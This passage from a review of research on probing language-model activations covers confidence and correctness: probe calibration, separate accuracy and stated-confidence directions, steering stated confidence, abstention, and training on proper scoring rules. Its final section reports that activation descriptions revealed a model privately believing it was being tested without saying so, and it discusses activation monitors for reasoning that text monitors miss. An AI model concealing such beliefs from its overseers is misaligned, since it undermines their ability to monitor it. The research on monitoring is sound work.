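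Even when a probe works across tasks, its probabilities may need recalibrating. *Grounding Probes* (2026) tests probes that detect unsupported statements in answers based on a given text. They were well calibrated over the whole test, where 34.9% of the answers contained such statements, but their calibration error on individual tasks reached 0.121.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

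In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used probes to investigate why stated confidence differs from accuracy. They studied Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They used one prompt to ask a model only for an answer, and another to ask only how confident it was that it could answer correctly. They measured the chance of success on a question as the share of 50 sampled answers that were right.

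The detailed results come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. A linear probe's reading correlated at 0.80 with the model's measured accuracy, even though the prompt had not mentioned confidence. On held-out questions, probes explained 55% of the variation in accuracy and 85% of the variation in stated confidence.

Miao and Ungar then compared the weights of the two probes using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of weights point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. The similarity stayed below 0.04 at every layer. They conclude that the model has the information it needs for calibrated confidence but does not use it when stating its confidence.

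They also report that the relationship reverses when a model has to solve a problem and rate its confidence in the same reply. For this test, they used the difference-of-means method to find one direction for high confidence and another for high accuracy. The cosine between the two directions rose to +0.26 at layer 21 when the model only rated its confidence, but fell as low as −0.63, at layer 15, when it did both tasks.

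Miao and Ungar call this reasoning contamination and suggest that the model mistakes the effort of a hard problem for engagement. But their joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The reversal may therefore come from the request to solve the problem afterwards, or from the different wording. It doesn't contradict Yoon and colleagues, who found that reasoning before giving a rating improved models' calibration.

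### What perpendicular weights can show

Two probes can have perpendicular weights even if the signals they read are closely related. Suppose an activation has two numbers, x and y, with equal variance and a correlation of 0.8 across questions. If accuracy depends only on x and stated confidence only on y, the probes' weights are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with a cosine of 0. Yet stated confidence explains 64% of the variation in accuracy.

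The difference-of-means directions in this example have a cosine of 0.98, because questions with a high x mostly have a high y. The choice of method may therefore explain part of the gap between Miao and Ungar's two results for separate prompts (below 0.04 and +0.26). Chance would also produce a cosine near zero, since two random directions in the 3,584 dimensions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations typically have a cosine of about 0.017 in size.

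Miao and Ungar anticipated the objection by finding ten directions for each signal instead of one and testing how much the two sets overlapped. When they deleted all ten accuracy directions from the activations, the probe for stated confidence kept 96–99% of its explanatory power. The accuracy probe kept 72–96% when they deleted the confidence directions instead.

This test would not detect the relationship in the example, because deleting x leaves y, and therefore stated confidence, unchanged. They also ran a test that would detect it, predicting each signal from only the other's ten directions. This explained at most 5.6% of the variation, compared with 64% in the example, so the two signals seem to share little in this experiment. But a base model hasn't been trained to answer requests for its confidence, so the result may not hold for chatbots.

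An encompassing regression would show more directly whether stated confidence adds anything to the probe's prediction of correctness, regardless of the angle between their weights.

### Steering the stated number

Steering means adding a chosen direction to a model's activations while it writes. Miao and Ungar asked a model for its confidence on the same question under 11 different instructions, ranging from "You are extremely uncertain about your mathematical abilities" to no added note. For each question, they subtracted the average activation when the model stated less than 25% from the average when it stated more than 75%. They averaged these differences across questions to get a direction that question difficulty cannot explain.

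Adding this direction raised stated confidence, and subtracting it lowered stated confidence. On MATH, Llama's average stated confidence was 18% with strong negative steering, 45% with no steering, and 86% with strong positive steering. A direction found on MATH also worked on the other three question sets, though its effect on Qwen was much smaller. Directions from base models also changed the stated confidence of their instruction-tuned versions.

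Miao and Ungar then used steering to make each model state what the probe predicted:

1. Use the accuracy probe to predict the chance of success on a question, and correct the prediction with isotonic regression.
2. On separate questions, measure the average confidence that each strength of steering produces.
3. Look up the strength that produces the predicted chance, and apply it while the model rates its confidence.
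4. Repeat the rating 50 times and take the average.

The table shows the results on MATH. Miao and Ungar compared the model's stated confidence with the share of 50 attempts that were right, so these errors can't be compared with scores for single answers.

| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, steered | Mean absolute error, unsteered | Mean absolute error, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.149 | 0.037 | 0.202 | 0.105 |
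| Mistral-7B | 0.351 | 0.033 | 0.400 | 0.093 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.360 | 0.107 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

With steering, ECE fell by a factor of 3.4 for Qwen, 4.0 for Llama and 10.6 for Mistral. But only the steered numbers were recalibrated, and they also used labelled questions to train the probe and fit the isotonic correction. A model that always stated its average accuracy would also have an ECE close to zero. A fair test would compare the steered numbers with recalibrated stated confidence and with the probe's own prediction, which a user could get without steering the model or asking it 50 times.

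The steering experiment shows that this direction controls the number a model states, but not that the model already had the knowledge, because the same procedure could make it state any target, including lottery numbers. The direction also comes from prompts that told the model how confident to sound, so it may reflect those instructions more than a judgment about the question.

### One internal state behind two signals

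*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, the study of abstention described earlier, reports a different result. It examined Gemma 3 27B's activations just before the model answered a multiple-choice question, at the colon after the word "Answer". Linear probes at that point explained 39% of the variation in the confidence the model later stated, and 58% of the variation in the confidence calculated from its token probabilities. Probes at the end of the question, before the model had read the options, explained almost none of the variation.

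Token-based confidence alone explained only about 12% of the variation in stated confidence, so the activations contained much more information about the stated number. When the activations were already used to predict either signal, adding the other signal raised the share of variation explained by less than 0.3 percentage points. According to the study, both signals are lossy readings of a richer internal state.

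The result for token-based confidence partly follows from how the model works, since it computes its answer probabilities from the activations at that same position. The link with stated confidence is more informative, because the model gave its rating in a separate request after seeing its answer. This link also fits Kumaran and colleagues' finding that the model stores an evaluation after answering and retrieves it later, provided that evaluation builds on an earlier one.

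The best probe for correctness, trained on the same activations, had an AUROC of only 0.59, slightly below the 0.62 of token-based confidence. With 1,000 questions, the probe may have had too few examples, but there was no sign of hidden knowledge about which answers were right. The extra information in this model's activations seems to be mainly about how confident the model will say it is.

### Does the model know more than it says?

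A probe can succeed by recognising hard questions, without detecting what the model knows. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) gives the example of a model that often gets history questions wrong. A probe that has learned to recognise history questions would predict failure on one about Lincoln even if the model knows the answer.

One remedy is to measure the obvious shortcuts and remove their effects, though this works only for shortcuts that someone has thought to measure. In the programming study, prompt length alone predicted success with an AUROC of 0.657. To keep a probe from using this shortcut, the study fits a straight line predicting each number in the activation from prompt length, then subtracts the prediction. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) instead corrects the probe's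 final score, subtracting what five such variables predict.

As a more general control, Ashuach and colleagues gave the same questions to a second model and trained a probe on its activations to predict whether the first model would answer correctly. The second model has no access to the first model's internal state, so its probe can use only the question and whatever the two models have in common. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2 9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of math questions.

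On the full question sets, probes on another model's activations predicted a model's success about as well as probes on its own, though Gemma's own probes had a small advantage on factual questions. But the models were both right or both wrong on 75–80% of questions, so a signal that predicted one model's success also predicted the other's well. Ashuach and colleagues therefore repeated the test, without retraining the probes, on only the questions where one model was right and the other wrong.

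On these factual questions, a model's own activations did better than the best rival probe in all nine combinations of model and question set. The advantage was small, about 5% of the gap between the best rival probe and perfect prediction. With a larger model, Qwen3-32B, included as a possible rival, Gemma's own activations had an advantage of 0.034 on TriviaQA. The reported figures imply that this raised AUROC from about 0.50 to 0.53. The advantage grew in the deeper layers, as it would if it came from retrieving facts. In mathematics, there was no measured advantage at any depth.

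These probes read the activations before the model had answered, so they couldn't detect uncertainty about a particular answer. But *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports a similar result when predictors see the answers. After training on MMLU questions and responses, Qwen2.5-72B predicted the correctness of Llama-3-70B's answers more accurately than Llama did. Qwen may have been able to answer more of the questions correctly, but any information only Llama had about its own answers wasn't enough to make up for that.

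Probes can also be more accurate than a model's stated verdicts when the model judges someone else's work. In *Grounding Probes*, four models read answers that other models had written. Probes on the readers' activations detected unsupported statements with AUROCs of 0.879 to 0.894, compared with 0.418 to 0.728 for the same readers' yes-or-no verdicts. The activations contained information that the verdicts lacked, but it concerned other models' answers, so it was not self-knowledge. The probes were also trained on labelled examples, while the readers gave their verdicts without such training.

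A probe can also find information that the model never uses. Miao and Ungar's steering changed the direction for stated confidence, so it doesn't show whether the model uses the accuracy direction. Cencerrado and colleagues found that when models replied "I don't know", their activations lay further towards the "wrong" end of the probe's direction than when they gave a wrong answer. This hints that models might use the accuracy direction, but obscure questions could cause both the reply and the low reading.

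The study of Gemma 3 27B intervened on a confidence signal and measured how often the model abstained. It built a steering direction from questions that the model had answered correctly with high or low confidence, then gave the model the option to abstain on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of them without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

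This is good evidence that the activations affect the decision, though the direction may partly represent abstaining. The study defined high confidence by how far the probability of the best answer exceeded that of the abstention option, so adding the direction should make the model more likely to answer. The push towards confidence did not make the model more accurate. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 53.7% with the strongest towards high confidence.

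Training provides better evidence that models can express more of what they know than they usually do. In *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model with 2p − p² for a right answer and −p² for a wrong one, where p is its stated confidence. This is a proper scoring rule, so the model maximizes its expected reward by stating its true chance of being right, q. That expected reward is q², so the model also gains by being right more often.

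Training lowered ECE from 0.383 to 0.049 and the Brier score from 0.504 to 0.166, while accuracy barely changed, from 34.5% to 35.8%. Always stating 35.8% would have given a Brier score of 0.230, so the trained model's stated confidence carried some information about which answers were correct. Guo and colleagues think that training sharpened a confidence signal already present in the model, because its internal representations stayed largely the same and its output changed most at the confidence digits.

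This training used marked answers, so the model may have learned some of its self-assessment from them, as a probe does. Still, the trained model can state a useful confidence without an outside probe. If the model already had most of this information before training, the confidence it originally stated was a poor report of what it could have said, though not necessarily of a belief it was acting on.

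### Translating activity into words

A probe can detect only what its labels define. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool, developed at Anthropic, that describes activations in ordinary language without labels. One copy of the model turns an activation into text, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text, and training rewards both for accurate rebuilding. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

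The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues still found that the descriptions became more informative during training, and they checked several findings by other methods. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic wants such tools because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so monitors that read only the text may miss more. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly.

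Translating a model's internal activity into words brings back the problem of working out how much confidence those words express. A description such as "unsure about the date" has no fixed probability, so a researcher would have to calibrate it on questions with known answers, like any other phrase.
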